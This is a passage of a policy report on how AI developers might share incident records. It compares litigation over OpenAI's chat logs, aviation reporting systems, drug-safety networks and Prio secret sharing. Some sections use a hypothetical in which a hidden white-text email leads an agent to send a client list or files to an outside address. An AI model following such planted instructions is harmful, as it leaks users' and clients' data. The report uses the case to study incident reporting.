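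OpenAI promised ChatGPT users that it would remove deleted chats from its systems within 30 days, unless it had to keep them for legal or security reasons. The New York Times and other publishers, who were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, suspected that deleted chats contained evidence. In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to make OpenAI preserve everything, but asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. On 13 May she found that OpenAI had still not said it would do so, and ordered it to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even where a user had requested deletion or a privacy law required it (Wang, 2025, *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*).

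The order was public, and OpenAI explained it to users about three weeks later in *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025). The company said it kept the data in a separate system that only a small, audited legal and security team could open. The order covered the free and ordinary paid versions of ChatGPT and many business customers who connected their own software to OpenAI's models. It didn't affect customers with a zero-retention agreement, because OpenAI had never stored their data.

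District Judge Sidney Stein left the order in place in June, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports. OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted data ended on 26 September 2025, after four and a half months, under the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep preserving chats from accounts linked to websites the publishers had named.

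In a separate dispute over access to logs, the publishers asked for 120 million logs and accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million, according to *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (Lee, 2026). Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) describes these as a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024 that left out business customers. In October 2025 OpenAI changed its offer, proposing to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' articles.

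This was close to a federated query. Wang rejected it, and Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026. As Lee explains, the court thought that conversations with no copied text could also matter, because they might show whether ChatGPT's answers compete with newspapers. Stein accepted that users had sincere privacy interests, but thought these were protected by the limited size of the sample, the removal of identifying details and a court order restricting use of the material.

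OpenAI says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* that it has since complied. The same page says that Anthropic, another AI developer, was willing to give five million of its users' conversations to its opponents in other litigation.

The publishers and OpenAI kept arguing about what OpenAI could find in its own records. In July 2026 the publishers asked for sanctions, and a lawyer for some of them claimed that OpenAI had for two years misrepresented its ability to search its training data and logs (O'Brien and Noveck (2026), *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*). OpenAI denied this in August (Moreno (2026), *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*). At the start of November the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on their main copyright claims (Rijo (2026), *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). Participants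 in an exchange built on federated queries could have the same dispute over an answer such as B's 0.

Spreading custody would not have protected OpenAI's users, because OpenAI would still have had the original logs. It would make more difference to a shared exchange. Suppose somebody sues C over one of its seven incidents, and the exchange keeps everyone's readable records in one store. A single demand to the custodian could then obtain material from A, D and E, who have nothing to do with the case. If each developer keeps its own records, the claimant has to go to each one separately. If the records are split into pieces held by different operators, a court would have to compel several operators to combine them, which it might well do if those operators were all in its own country.

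### The funding scare at CVE

The CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) programme gives each publicly known software flaw a number so that everyone can tell which flaw a warning or patch refers to. The non-profit MITRE runs it with money from the US government. On 15 April 2025, MITRE warned the programme's board that its contract would run out the next day. CISA extended the contract at the last moment, and the service continued.

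Users who had treated the programme as permanent had about a day's notice that it might stop, though it leaked no secrets and lost no data. Public copies of the existing list would have survived, but without a common programme, different companies could have given the same new flaw different numbers. More copies of the list wouldn't have prevented this, but several independent funders would have made a shutdown less likely.

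An exchange that hides its records is more fragile because it can't keep public copies as backups. Suppose five operators hold the pieces of A's log and any three can reconstruct it together. The pooled copy survives if two operators close, but it is lost if a third closes and its pieces disappear too. Lowering the threshold to two would let the copy survive another closure, but any two operators could then collude to read it. If the same government grant funds all five operators, they might also all close in the same month.

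### One strong store or many weak ones

A well-run centre may be safer than five companies each looking after their own records. The CISA case offers some support for this. CISA had stored the encryption keys separately from the files, and it noticed the intruder within days and shut the system down. Many small firms would have done none of this. A centre can also afford full-time security staff, whereas a young AI company may have one engineer who handles security alongside other work.

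A calculation with invented odds shows how strong this argument can be. Suppose the central store has a 2% chance of a breach in a year, each of the five developers has a 10% chance, and any breach exposes every record in the breached store.

| Where the 15 records are | Average number exposed per year | Chance that at least one gets out | Chance that all 15 get out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central store only | 0.3 | 2% | 2% |
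| With the developers only | 1.5 | 34% | 0.01% |
| Both | 1.8 | 36% | 2% |

(B has no incident records to lose, so the second row depends on four companies. The figures assume that breaches are independent.) Central storage exposes far fewer records on average, but developers should keep their own records if the aim is to avoid losing everything at once.

The third row is the realistic case for a central AI incident exchange. A must keep its own logs to run and repair its product, so sending a copy to the centre creates another place they can be stolen from. The argument for a strong centre works best where participants can delete their own copies afterwards, but SAFE's draft would require members to keep theirs. The 2% figure for the centre may also be too optimistic, because the centre would be such an attractive target.

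Participants also have to find out whether a centre is well run. DigiNotar had a physically secured server room, special hardware for its keys and a network divided into 24 segments. Fox-IT's investigators found that its firewall allowed many exceptions to those divisions, and iTnews' *DigiNotar investigators uncover woeful security* summed up their findings as a lack of basic security controls. Browser makers trusted the company until after the attack. The reassuring details about the CISA break-in come from CISA itself.

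Splitting the records among several operators can lower the risk. Suppose five operators are as weak as the developers, each with a 10% chance of a breach in a given year, and reading a record requires pieces from any three of them. If the breaches are independent, the chance that an attacker gets into at least three operators in the same year is about 0.9%, less than half the risk at the strong centre. But if all five use the same remote-access device, and there is a 2% chance that someone finds a way through it, the split store is no safer than the central one.

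## Aviation safety data and its trusted analysts

American aviation relies on trusted outsiders to handle safety records. Since 1976 pilots and other staff have sent confidential accounts of their mistakes to NASA, which has no power to punish them and keeps their names from the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Since 2007 airlines have also shared flight-recorder data and staff reports for analysis by MITRE, the non-profit that runs the CVE programme. Neither the FAA nor rival airlines can see most of the data MITRE receives, but MITRE's own analysts can.

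### A pilot's report to NASA

In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop in Virginia after its crew misunderstood an instruction and descended too early. Everyone on board died. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that this airline warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines' pilots. The FAA asked NASA to run such a system because NASA had no role in enforcement. The resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) has received over 2.3 million reports and now usually gets more than 10,000 a month.

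Suppose a first officer misreads a chart today and descends 400 feet too early. She fills in NASA's form online or on paper. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes what happens next:

1. Staff stamp the report with the date. Within five working days, two analysts read it and decide how much further work it needs.
2. If the captain has reported the same event, they combine the two reports into one record.
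3. If the chart itself looks misleading, NASA can send a warning, without names, to whoever is able to correct it.
4. An analyst may telephone the first officer to clear up anything she left vague.
5. NASA returns the top strip of the form, which carries her name and address, as proof that she reported. It deletes the same details from its electronic files.
6. Analysts sort the report into standard categories, check the coding and put the anonymous version in a public database. NASA then destroys the original.

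In 2018, AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, said that about 7% of reports reached the public database. It also said that the analysts were 28 employees of Booz Allen Hamilton, a consulting firm, working in a company building. The first officer therefore has to trust a private contractor as well as NASA, since the analysts can read her name until they return the strip.

Because NASA destroys the originals, a thief or a court could get names only from reports it was still processing, but nobody can telephone the first officer again if her report turns out to matter a year later. Publishing the anonymous text suits aviation better than it would suit AI. A misleading chart doesn't become more dangerous when strangers read about it. The white-text email in developer A's incident, however, would still work as an attack with every name removed.

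### What the reporter gets in return

The FAA encourages reporting by giving up some of its power to punish. Under the current rules, which NASA's briefing reproduces, it will not fine the first officer or suspend her licence if she meets four conditions:

- She broke the rule inadvertently.
- The event involved no crime or accident and did not show that she was unqualified.
- The FAA has not found her in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
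- She can prove that she reported within 10 days of the event, or of when she should have known about it.

The returned strip proves that she filed the report. If the FAA learns of the descent from radar, it can still formally find that she broke a rule, but it cannot impose the penalty. The FAA also promises not to use her report against her, and NASA promises not to provide qualifying reports for disciplinary use (NASA, 2021). Reports of crimes and accidents do not get these protections. Under an earlier version of the rules, the FAA's *Advisory Circular 00-46D*, NASA passed those reports on with names attached.

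The programme claims that "no reporter's identity has ever been breached by the ASRS", in a statement AOPA quoted in 2018. This is NASA's own account, but a serious breach would have been hard to keep quiet, because a pilot who lost her licence over a leaked report would have had good reason to complain publicly.

The reports are less reliable as statistics. The FAA cautions that many events go unreported and that some people file mainly to reduce their own blame. It also notes that even senior pilots' estimates of how far an aircraft dropped in turbulence often differ considerably from the flight recorder's measurements. To find out how often something happens, analysts need data from the recorders, which belong to the airlines.

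### From the airlines' servers to a central store

Many airlines routinely download data from their aircraft to look for unsafe patterns, such as landings that are too fast. They also collect reports from staff. These records could embarrass an airline or end a pilot's career, and the FAA spent about ten years working out legal protections with airlines and pilots' unions before it issued guidance on flight-data programmes in 2004. That year NASA began working with airlines, employee groups and the FAA on archives that would let analysts study such records while the records stayed with the airlines. The Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme (ASIAS) grew out of this and related projects and started in October 2007.

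AeroSafety World's *Preventive Fusion* (2008) describes the original design of ASIAS, which seven airlines had joined by April 2008. Each airline kept its records on its own premises. Software removed identities, calculated summary figures and sent only those figures, encrypted, to MITRE, which stored them. ASIAS was thus an early working example of the federated query.

In a report to Congress, the FAA (2020) explained that airlines had at first refused to provide data to ASIAS unless it stayed in their own data centres. This made the analytical tools inefficient and the system slow. As the airlines came to trust ASIAS, they agreed to move to central storage. The FAA doesn't say when they agreed, but the move must have come after the 2008 description. In 2016, *Avionics and Aviation Communications Systems*, from the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU), listed ASIAS among programmes that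 store flight data centrally.

The airlines had a distributed system that worked and chose to centralise it, which is evidence against having AI developers keep their records in-house permanently. However, the FAA was explaining to Congress why it needed a new central platform, so it had a reason to stress the old system's faults. Software for querying several databases at once has also improved since 2007. The case shows more clearly that wary companies may start sharing under a distributed design and later accept a custodian they have come to know.

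Analysts mostly studied each type of data separately until a second agreement in 2015. According to ASIAS, its members then agreed to let it join their data flight by flight, so that an analyst could see one flight's recorder data, pilot's report, radar track and weather together. Totals from separate servers can't show which records belong to the same flight. If one airline reports 40 steep descents and 12 complaints about air traffic control, nobody can tell from the totals whether any of the complaints concerned the steep descents.

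ASIAS removes aircraft registration numbers and encrypts details that identify a flight before joining the data. This protects the flight from a casual reader, but a joined record is easier to trace than separate ones. Anyone who knew the runway and the minute of landing could probably find the flight in ordinary radar data. ASIAS credits the joined data with making possible a 2021 study of faults in the radio signals that guide aircraft to the runway. The study led the FAA to issue a safety alert.

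### The rules on studies and access

An executive board must approve every ASIAS analysis. Its members come from the FAA, NASA, airlines, manufacturers and labour organisations, so neither the FAA nor a rival airline can order MITRE to analyse an airline's data. Each airline signs an agreement with MITRE on how MITRE may store, use and share the data. The programme's principles allow the data to be used only to find and reduce safety problems across the system, not to punish anyone.

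The table draws on a 2013 audit report by the US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, *FAA's Safety Data Analysis and Sharing System Shows Progress*, which covers who had access.

| Who | What they could see in 2013 |
|---|---|
| MITRE's analysts | The data that airlines submitted, after the airlines had removed crew and company names |
| An airline | Its own data beside a combined figure for similar airlines |
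| FAA staff with confidential accounts, about 70 in all | The parts of the online portal that their permissions covered |
| Most FAA safety inspectors | None of the confidential data |

Leaving out company names gives airlines little protection from MITRE, which could hardly show an airline its own figures without knowing whose they were. The auditors also describe MITRE asking individual airlines to correct poor data.

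The inspectors were excluded deliberately, and this limited their oversight of airlines. Of 292 inspectors and analysts who knew of ASIAS, 216 told the auditors that access to national trends would improve their oversight. An inspector could, for example, learn that other airlines were having trouble with an aircraft type that the airline she oversaw had just bought. FAA officials replied that the data were never meant for supervising airlines. The FAA had promised to start sharing the trends with inspectors by 2010, then postponed this to 2015. A follow-up by the DOT Office of Inspector General (2021) found that inspectors still had no access to them.

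Inspectors still knew something about their own airlines. AeroSafety World reported that airlines briefed local FAA offices every quarter on trends in their flight data, without handing the data over, and that an FAA inspector usually sat on the committee that reviewed an airline's pilot reports. Most inspectors did not have comparisons between airlines. This rule was strict, because a national trend does not identify any company. The airlines may have thought the strictness worthwhile, since they can stop contributing at any time.

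### What the pooled data revealed

In December 2007, the board approved its first major study, on cockpit alarms that warn pilots of high ground. Crews approaching several mountain airports kept getting these alarms for no obvious reason, and the FAA feared that pilots would become slow to respond to them.

Flight recorders showed where the aircraft had been when the alarms sounded. Analysts compared these positions with terrain maps, radar tracks and the minimum altitudes that air traffic controllers use in each area. At one airport, radar showed that at least six arrivals dropped below a minimum in one day. By April 2008 the analysts had found that controllers were giving some crews very sharp turns or steep descents, and they suspected that the version of the alarm software mattered too.

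By combining the airlines' data with the FAA's radar tracks, analysts found that the way controllers directed traffic was partly causing the alarms. An airline looking only at its own alarms might have blamed its pilots and retrained them. The analysts later used the findings to locate other places with frequent alarms, and a joint government and industry team adopted three safety measures in response.

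Pooling can also uncover events too rare for any single company to notice. In 2006 an airliner crashed in Lexington, Kentucky, after its crew took off from the wrong runway. Researchers then searched 5.4 million records, many of them from ASRS, and found 116 earlier wrong-runway events. Jay Pardee, an FAA director, told AeroSafety World that probably no single airline's database would have revealed more than one. But many of these reports were already in shared databases before the crash, and nobody connected them until they knew what to look for.

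It is hard to say how much safer ASIAS has made flying. The auditors found that confidential ASIAS data had produced five of the 76 safety measures the joint team had identified since 2007. That is a modest share after six years, although 12 of the 44 member airlines were still waiting for the programme to add their flight data.

Safety data helps only if someone acts on it. In Denver, ASIAS helped a team study the risk of collisions between aircraft landing on parallel runways, and in 2022 the airport adopted a new approach route as a result. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026) lists a lack of proactive data sharing and analysis by the FAA and the US Army among the safety issues. The NTSB, which investigated the accident, found that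 the FAA's failure to review available data regularly was part of the probable cause. This finding is about the FAA and not MITRE, but it shows that a country can run a widely admired data-sharing programme and still miss a danger.

### Why airlines trust MITRE

ASIAS keeps competitors and the regulator from seeing the full corpus by contract and by placing the data in a separate institution. No technical barrier keeps the analyst, MITRE, from seeing all of it. The agreement forbids a MITRE employee from copying an airline's records but can't prevent it. MITRE is also as exposed as any custodian to break-ins and court orders.

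The airlines trust MITRE partly because it flies no aircraft and enforces no rules, so it gains little from knowing that one airline lands faster than another. The FAA says MITRE's status as a federally funded research centre also let it offer a neutral site where the data could be protected from disclosure. NASA, which runs ASRS, is in a similar position. Neither is wholly independent of the regulator, however, because the FAA pays for ASRS and MITRE runs a research centre for the FAA.

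The contributors can also watch what happens to their data. Airlines and unions sit on the board and join the teams that carry out studies, so they would have a good chance of noticing if the FAA tried to turn a study into an investigation. They also didn't have to trust MITRE with everything at once, because they began by sending summaries and decided on the rest after seeing how it handled them.

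An analyst who can read the records can also correct them. The 2013 audit found that airlines put similar staff reports into different categories, and MITRE re-sorted the reports into common ones. One airline was capturing only 60 to 75% of its flight data because it lacked maintenance staff to download the rest. A coordinator that saw only that airline's totals might have assumed the missing flights were safe, just as it might misread developer B's 0.

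### The missing AI equivalent

AI has no established counterpart to either system. In July 2026, *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) still recommended that NIST set up a voluntary, anonymised database similar to ASRS. SAFE is modelled on ASRS but lacks its independent recipient and legal protection.

NIST would be a reasonable host, since it writes standards and does not punish companies. The immunity would be harder to copy. The FAA can credibly promise pilots immunity because it is the body that would otherwise fine them or suspend their licences. No American agency licenses AI developers, and a developer with an incident to report has more to fear from lawsuits by its customers. An agency can't waive the accounting firm's right to sue A, which only legislation could limit.

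An engineer at A who wanted to report a near miss without A's approval would also need protection from her employer, which immunity from a regulator would not provide. When NASA (2021) presented the ASRS model for use in cybersecurity, it stressed that ASRS is not a whistleblowing system.

It would also be harder to hide who sent a report with AI than in aviation. Many airlines fly the same types of aircraft, so a report about a Boeing 737 can omit the airline's name and still be useful to other airlines. AI developers usually build their own models, so the exact model version, which investigators need, would reveal the developer.

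Comparisons with an average have the same weakness. By 2020 ASIAS had 45 commercial carriers, and an figure for a large group of them reveals little about any one carrier. With only five AI developers, a member could remove its own figure from a small group's average and learn a good deal about its rivals, much as subtracting published totals revealed C's 7.

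## Drug safety monitoring without a central patient database

The airlines in ASIAS first kept their records on their own servers and later moved them to a central store. The US Vaccine Safety Datalink, which is used to look for side effects of vaccines, did the reverse. It pooled patients' records at a government agency for about ten years and then left them with the health plans. The Sentinel System, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses to check drugs already on sale, has left records with insurers and health systems from the start, and its coordinating centre sends them federated queries.

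### One question about a drug

In 2007 Congress required the FDA to set up a safety monitoring network for drugs and other medical products. According to Abbott's *Sentinel Initiative as a Knowledge Commons*, the agency could have governed the network by regulation but chose contracts, so it had to persuade the companies holding the data to join.

Suppose the FDA wants to know whether a new blood thinner causes more serious bleeding than an old one. The drugs and numbers here are invented, but the steps follow two of the Sentinel Initiative's own descriptions, *How Sentinel Works* and *Active Surveillance of Medical Product Use in the FDA's Sentinel*.

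1. The FDA and the Sentinel Operations Center settle the details, such as which diagnoses count as serious bleeding and how soon after the prescription they must occur.
2. The centre writes a program and sends it to every data partner with relevant records.
3. Each partner runs the program on its own computers.
4. The partner's staff review the output, remove anything that directly identifies a patient, and send it back.
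5. The centre combines the results and gives them to the FDA.

One program can run everywhere because the partners have already converted their records to a common data model, a fixed set of tables with the same columns and codes at every site. For one patient, the program might use these rows:

| Table | Entry for patient 1042 | What the program does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolment | Covered from 1 January 2023 to 31 December 2024 | Confirms that the insurer would have seen her medical bills in this period |
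| Dispensing | New blood thinner, 3 March 2024, 30 days' supply | Counts her as a new user, since she had no earlier prescription |
| Diagnosis | Stomach bleed, in hospital, 19 March 2024 | Counts a bleed during treatment |

The program adds one to the number of new users and one to the number of bleeds. The centre receives the partner's totals and never sees patient 1042's rows.

Sentinel can calculate rates, because the dispensing table shows how many people took the drug and the enrolment table shows how long each person was covered by an insurer that would have recorded a bleed. Systems that collect reports of side effects can't do this. The Scientist's *The FDA's New Adverse Event Dashboard* points out that such reports don't show how many people used a drug, and that press coverage can cause a surge in reports even when the drug is no more dangerous than before. The five developers'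 15 incidents can't give a rate either, because nobody has counted the agent sessions in which nothing went wrong.

### Sentinel's size and present state

By October 2025, the Sentinel Initiative's partners had 541.5 million patient identifiers in their databases. This exceeds the US population partly because people who change health plans may get a second identifier. About 138.7 million people were still adding new data. The system had 16 health plans in 2015, according to Fahey's *The Pioneering Role of the Vaccine Safety Datalink Project* (2015), and later had 17 data partners.

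More than 120 of Sentinel's drug studies have contributed to FDA decisions or discussions since 2016, according to Sentinel Initiative's *What's Happening with Sentinel*. The programme made this count itself and doesn't report how many of those studies changed a decision.

Sentinel's coordinating centre sometimes receives more than totals. Carelon Research, one of the data partners, says it has shared either aggregate data or "limited, minimum necessary data". A limited dataset can contain a row for each patient, without names. Sentinel therefore prevents the centre from holding all the data, but still allows it to see some individual records.

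In March 2026 the FDA centralised some other health data by launching a single platform to replace seven databases of side-effect reports. People had already sent these reports to the government, and the change did not move the Sentinel partners' records. *The FDA Sentinel Real World Evidence Data Enterprise (RWE-DE)* (2024) describes another distributed network, which the FDA's programme added to link doctors' records to insurance claims.

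Health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. wants more direct access. In June, *RFK Jr. Seeks To Peek at Americans’ Medical Records* (Seitz and Tahir, 2026) reported that he was seeking records through state organisations that help hospitals exchange them, to look for a link between vaccines and autism. Researchers have studied that link for decades and rejected it. Truthout's reprint of the article, *RFK Jr. Pursues Federal Government Access to Americans’ Medical Records*, says his department had not explained how it would protect the data. In October the department announced a plan that includes an updated vaccine monitoring system, according to *HHS launches new plan to strengthen vaccine injury research, reporting* (Alvarado, 2026).

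Kennedy's project shows why a data holder may want to keep its records even if it trusts the present coordinator. A new government can change what the coordinator looks for. If the records are in a central store, the new leadership already has them. Under Sentinel's design, the new leadership would have to send the partners a program to run, and they could refuse, although a partner that depends on government contracts might find refusing difficult.

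### The Vaccine Safety Datalink before and after

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, set up the Vaccine Safety Datalink in 1990 with four health systems. Once a year, each system sent the CDC de-identified files on its members' vaccinations and medical visits, and the CDC merged them. Fahey recounts that the merged data were at least six months old.

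Fahey dates the switch to a distributed design to 2001. From then on, each plan kept its files on its own server and sent only the data needed for a particular study to the CDC or to researchers at other plans. The Institute of Medicine's *Vaccine Safety Research, Data Access, and Public Trust* (2005) explains that the contract took effect in September 2002 and made the plans the owners of all data from 2001 onwards. The CDC kept the older files.

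Fahey says the new design gave the plans more control, better protection for their members' privacy and confidence that researchers would use the data only for approved studies. He worked for the insurers' association that held the contract, so he had good access to the plans' views but also a reason to present them favourably. The Institute of Medicine, which advises the government, called the reasons for the new contract terms "unclear". It also noted that the plans competed and might not want rivals to learn about their customers or business practices.

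Outside researchers lost the most, because they could not use data from 2001 or later for any new study, while researchers at the CDC and the plans could. To recheck a published study, an outsider needed approval from the ethics board of every plan whose data it included, so a single refusal prevented a full reanalysis. The Institute of Medicine doubted that confidentiality justified these restrictions, because outsiders already had to work in a secure government data centre that checked everything they took away. An AI exchange could have the same problem if developers let their own staff run queries but kept out academics and journalists.

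The main gain was speed. The plans began producing files updated weekly, and in 2005 the Datalink started to monitor new vaccines almost as people received them. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* (Davis, 2013) describes how a coordinating centre sent code to each site and got back five to ten variables a week, such as the number of people vaccinated and the number who then had a particular illness. The monitoring showed that children who received a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox were about twice as likely to have seizures as children who received the chickenpox vaccine as a separate injection (a ratio of 1.98, 95% confidence interval 1.43 to 2.73). The CDC then recommended separate injections for the first dose in young children, unless parents preferred the combined vaccine.

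The Datalink may not have had to leave records with the plans to get this speed. Fahey credits the distributed design, which also spread the plans' work over the year. But the plans could in principle have sent weekly files to a central store, and the Institute of Medicine reported in 2005 that updates were still only annual.

### Combining results from separate sites

To return to the blood thinner, suppose two partners send the centre these totals:

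| | New drug: patients | New drug: bleeds | Old drug: patients | Old drug: bleeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site 1 | 1,000 | 40 (4%) | 4,000 | 80 (2%) |
| Site 2 | 4,000 | 40 (1%) | 1,000 | 5 (0.5%) |
| Added together | 5,000 | 80 (1.6%) | 5,000 | 85 (1.7%) |

The risk on the new drug is twice as high at each site, yet the bottom row makes the new drug look slightly safer. This is because most of its users are at site 2, where patients bleed less often whichever drug they take.

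The centre can avoid this mistake by comparing the drugs within each site first. At the old drug's rate of 2%, site 1's 1,000 patients on the new drug would have had 20 bleeds. At site 2, where the old drug's rate was 0.5%, the 4,000 patients on the new drug would also have had 20. That makes 40 expected bleeds against 80 actual ones, a ratio of 2. An analyst with all 10,000 individual records would use the same eight numbers in this calculation and get the same answer.

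The patients on the two drugs may also differ within a site. If doctors at site 1 give the new drug mainly to older people, the site has to send separate counts for each age group, and perhaps also split them by sex and by whether patients have each of several illnesses. Ten age groups, two sexes and five yes-or-no illnesses make 640 combinations for each drug, many with only a few patients.

Regression, a method that estimates the effects of many factors at once, avoids such large tables. In its simplest form it fits a straight line to pairs of numbers, such as each patient's age x and blood pressure y. For n patients, the slope of the line is

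b = (n Σxy − Σx Σy) / (n Σx² − (Σx)²)

where Σ means "add up over all patients". Each site can calculate n and the four sums for its own patients. The centre adds the sites' figures together and gets exactly the slope it would have got from the pooled records. For yes-or-no outcomes such as bleeding, the centre usually needs several rounds. It sends out a trial estimate, collects new sums based on it, improves the estimate and repeats this until the result stops changing.

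*Distributed Regression Analysis Application in Large Distributed Data Networks* tested such a method by fitting the same model twice, once from site summaries and once from pooled individual records. The model estimated the effect of an exposure, adjusting for age, body mass index, other illnesses, race, use of health care and other factors. Both versions gave an effect of −0.58160 with a standard error of 0.05275, and the two estimates differed by less than a trillionth, which is no more than rounding error.

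*Privacy-protecting estimation of adjusted risk ratios using modified Poisson regression* reached a similar result for another method, using both simulated and real data. It also compared this approach with meta-analysis, in which each site calculates its own final estimate and the centre averages them. Meta-analysis reveals less about each site but is generally approximate. It works badly when events are rare, because a site with no bleeds in the old-drug group cannot calculate a ratio.

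These comparisons show that the arithmetic works when every site has prepared its data correctly, but not whether a remote analyst would notice bad data. Davis describes a trial run on old records in which an outdated whooping cough vaccine appeared to cause fewer seizures than its safer replacement. The researchers looked at the crude data from each site and found that recorded seizure rates had risen over time, probably because the plans had improved their data collection. The newer vaccine looked worse because children received it in the later years.

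### Limits of the distributed design

Partners have to do a lot of work before anyone can query their data. Davis says that turning a health plan's administrative records into research data often took several full-time programmers. Someone also has to know the local records well. Fahey describes a plan whose patient visits appeared to fall when it introduced a new records system. The plan's own researchers could recognise this as a change in the data.

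Unexpected questions are slow to answer. If the FDA wants to see the bleeds broken down by kidney function, the centre has to write another program, and every partner has to run it and review the output. *Addressing data privacy in matched studies via virtual pooling* describes the same problem in meta-analysis, where a follow-up question can require every site to repeat its work. Davis advised against adding questions to the weekly vaccine checks because each addition made the sites' work slower and more expensive.

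People who change insurers are also hard to follow. Suppose patient 1042 had switched on 10 March, a week after she got the drug. Her first insurer would have only the record of the drug, and her second only the record of the bleed. The program uses the enrolment table to stop following her when her cover ends, so it doesn't wrongly record that she was fine for the whole month, but it still misses the bleed. *Privacy-preserving data sharing infrastructures for medical research* found that none of the tools it examined for this kind of distributed analysis could recognise the same person at two sites without additional measures.

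Organisers can arrange some links between records in advance. During the 2009 flu pandemic, a programme that later became part of Sentinel linked insurers' claims to several states' vaccination registers, because many people had been vaccinated outside their usual health plan. Sentinel has also linked 13.5 million deliveries to the babies' records, mainly through family insurance numbers, which work less well when mother and baby have different health plans.

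Small counts create a conflict between privacy and safety. If a table reports one bleed in a woman aged 87 at a small health plan, her neighbours may be able to work out who she is. A partner could refuse to report any count from 1 to 4, but then ten partners with two cases of liver failure each would report none of the 20 cases. Rare side effects are among the main reasons to combine data from so many people. (Even larger totals can reveal an individual if the coordinator asks enough overlapping questions.)

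### Could AI developers use the same design?

A federated query for AI might count the sessions in which an agent read a message from outside and then sent a file to an address the user had not mentioned. Each developer would run the query on its own logs and return the count along with its total number of sessions. If developer A had 3 incidents in 100,000 sessions and developer C had 7 in a million, A's rate would be more than four times C's, although C had more incidents. An exchange that collected only incident reports could not calculate these rates because it would not have the session totals.

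The developers would first need a common format. Medical records were already partly standardised because insurers pay for care using standard codes for drugs, diagnoses and procedures. AI developers have no billing system that requires similar codes for what an agent did or why it failed. A program can use OpenTelemetry's field names to find the text of a message, but not to determine whether an instruction in it was hostile. The same query could also count the same behaviour differently if A keeps each session as one log while D records every tool call separately.

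An attack that crosses from one developer's agent to another's resembles the patient who changes insurers. Suppose A's agent reads the white-text email and asks D's agent for the client list, and D's agent sends it. A's log records a request to another agent, and D's log records an ordinary instruction from a permitted partner. Each developer may truthfully report no incident. Connecting the two logs would require the agents to pass on a shared session number, which the developers would need to agree on before the attack. An attacker who opened a new account with each developer would be even harder to trace.

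If each developer followed the small-count rule and withheld counts from 1 to 4, the coordinator would see B's 0 and C's 7 but miss the other eight incidents. Without the rule, D's single incident could identify a particular customer.

Some questions also need more than counts. In its first three years, the Datalink's rapid monitoring produced ten warnings of possible vaccine problems. One led to a change in national policy, and investigators traced the other nine to causes such as data errors and changes in coding. For more detail, they could check patients' charts at the health plans. An AI exchange would need a similar right to have someone examine the original logs after a worrying result, as Ezell and colleagues propose for incident investigations.

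Health plans have less reason to hide a bad result than AI developers do. An insurer doesn't make the blood thinner and may even save money if the FDA finds that the drug is dangerous. But C would be searching for failures of its own product, and could interpret an ambiguous session in its own favour. The nearest equivalent to an insurer would be a large customer or cloud company that used agents from several developers and kept its own logs, though it might not have the agents' reasoning traces.

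Finally, Sentinel's centre needs each partner's figures to make comparisons within sites. Even if C's logs never left its servers, an AI coordinator using the same method would learn how many sessions C handled and how many incidents it had. Like the health plans, C might want to keep the size of its business secret.

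## Phone telemetry split between two servers

An exchange can work out the total of 15 incidents without revealing any individual developer's count to anyone else, even the coordinator. Each developer splits its count into two random-looking numbers and sends one to each of two servers run by different organisations. Henry Corrigan-Gibbs and Dan Boneh described a system of this kind in *Prio* (2017), and Apple and Google used it during the Covid-19 pandemic to collect statistics from phones in the United States.

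### Adding up hidden counts

Prio uses additive secret sharing, which splits a number into pieces that add up to it. The arithmetic is modular. Modulo 101, for example, the numbers run from 0 to 100 and then start again, so 104 counts as 3.

Developer A has 3 incidents. It picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 58, and sends it to the first server. It sends 46 to the second server, because 58 + 46 = 104, which counts as 3 after subtracting 101. The other developers do the same.

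| Developer | True count | Share for server 1 | Share for server 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 58 | 46 |
| B | 0 | 90 | 11 |
| C | 7 | 12 | 96 |
| D | 1 | 77 | 25 |
| E | 4 | 35 | 70 |
| Sum modulo 101 | 15 | 70 | 46 |

The first server's shares add up to 272, which is 70 after subtracting 101 twice. The second server's add up to 248, which is 46 after the same subtraction. The servers release only these two subtotals, which add up to 116, or 15 after subtracting 101 once more.

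The first server has received 12 from C. The other share must be 96 if C's count is 7, 89 if it is 0, and 38 if it is 50. Every possible count fits exactly one second share, and C picked 12 at random, independently of its count, so the 12 is no evidence for any particular count. The second server can't learn the count from its 96 either. C's count would be 0 if the first share were 5, and C was as likely to pick 5 as 12. A faster computer wouldn't help either server, because neither share alone contains any information about the count.

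The modulus has to be larger than any possible total. With a modulus of 101, a true total of 116 would also come out as 15, so real systems use much larger numbers.

### Exposure notifications

The phones in Apple and Google's exposure notification system exchanged codes over Bluetooth. If a user tested positive and chose to report it, phones that had recently been nearby alerted their owners. Each phone did its own matching, so health authorities couldn't tell how many alerts people were getting. Apple and Google's *Exposure Notification Privacy-preserving Analytics (ENPA)* (2021) describes how they used Prio to find out.

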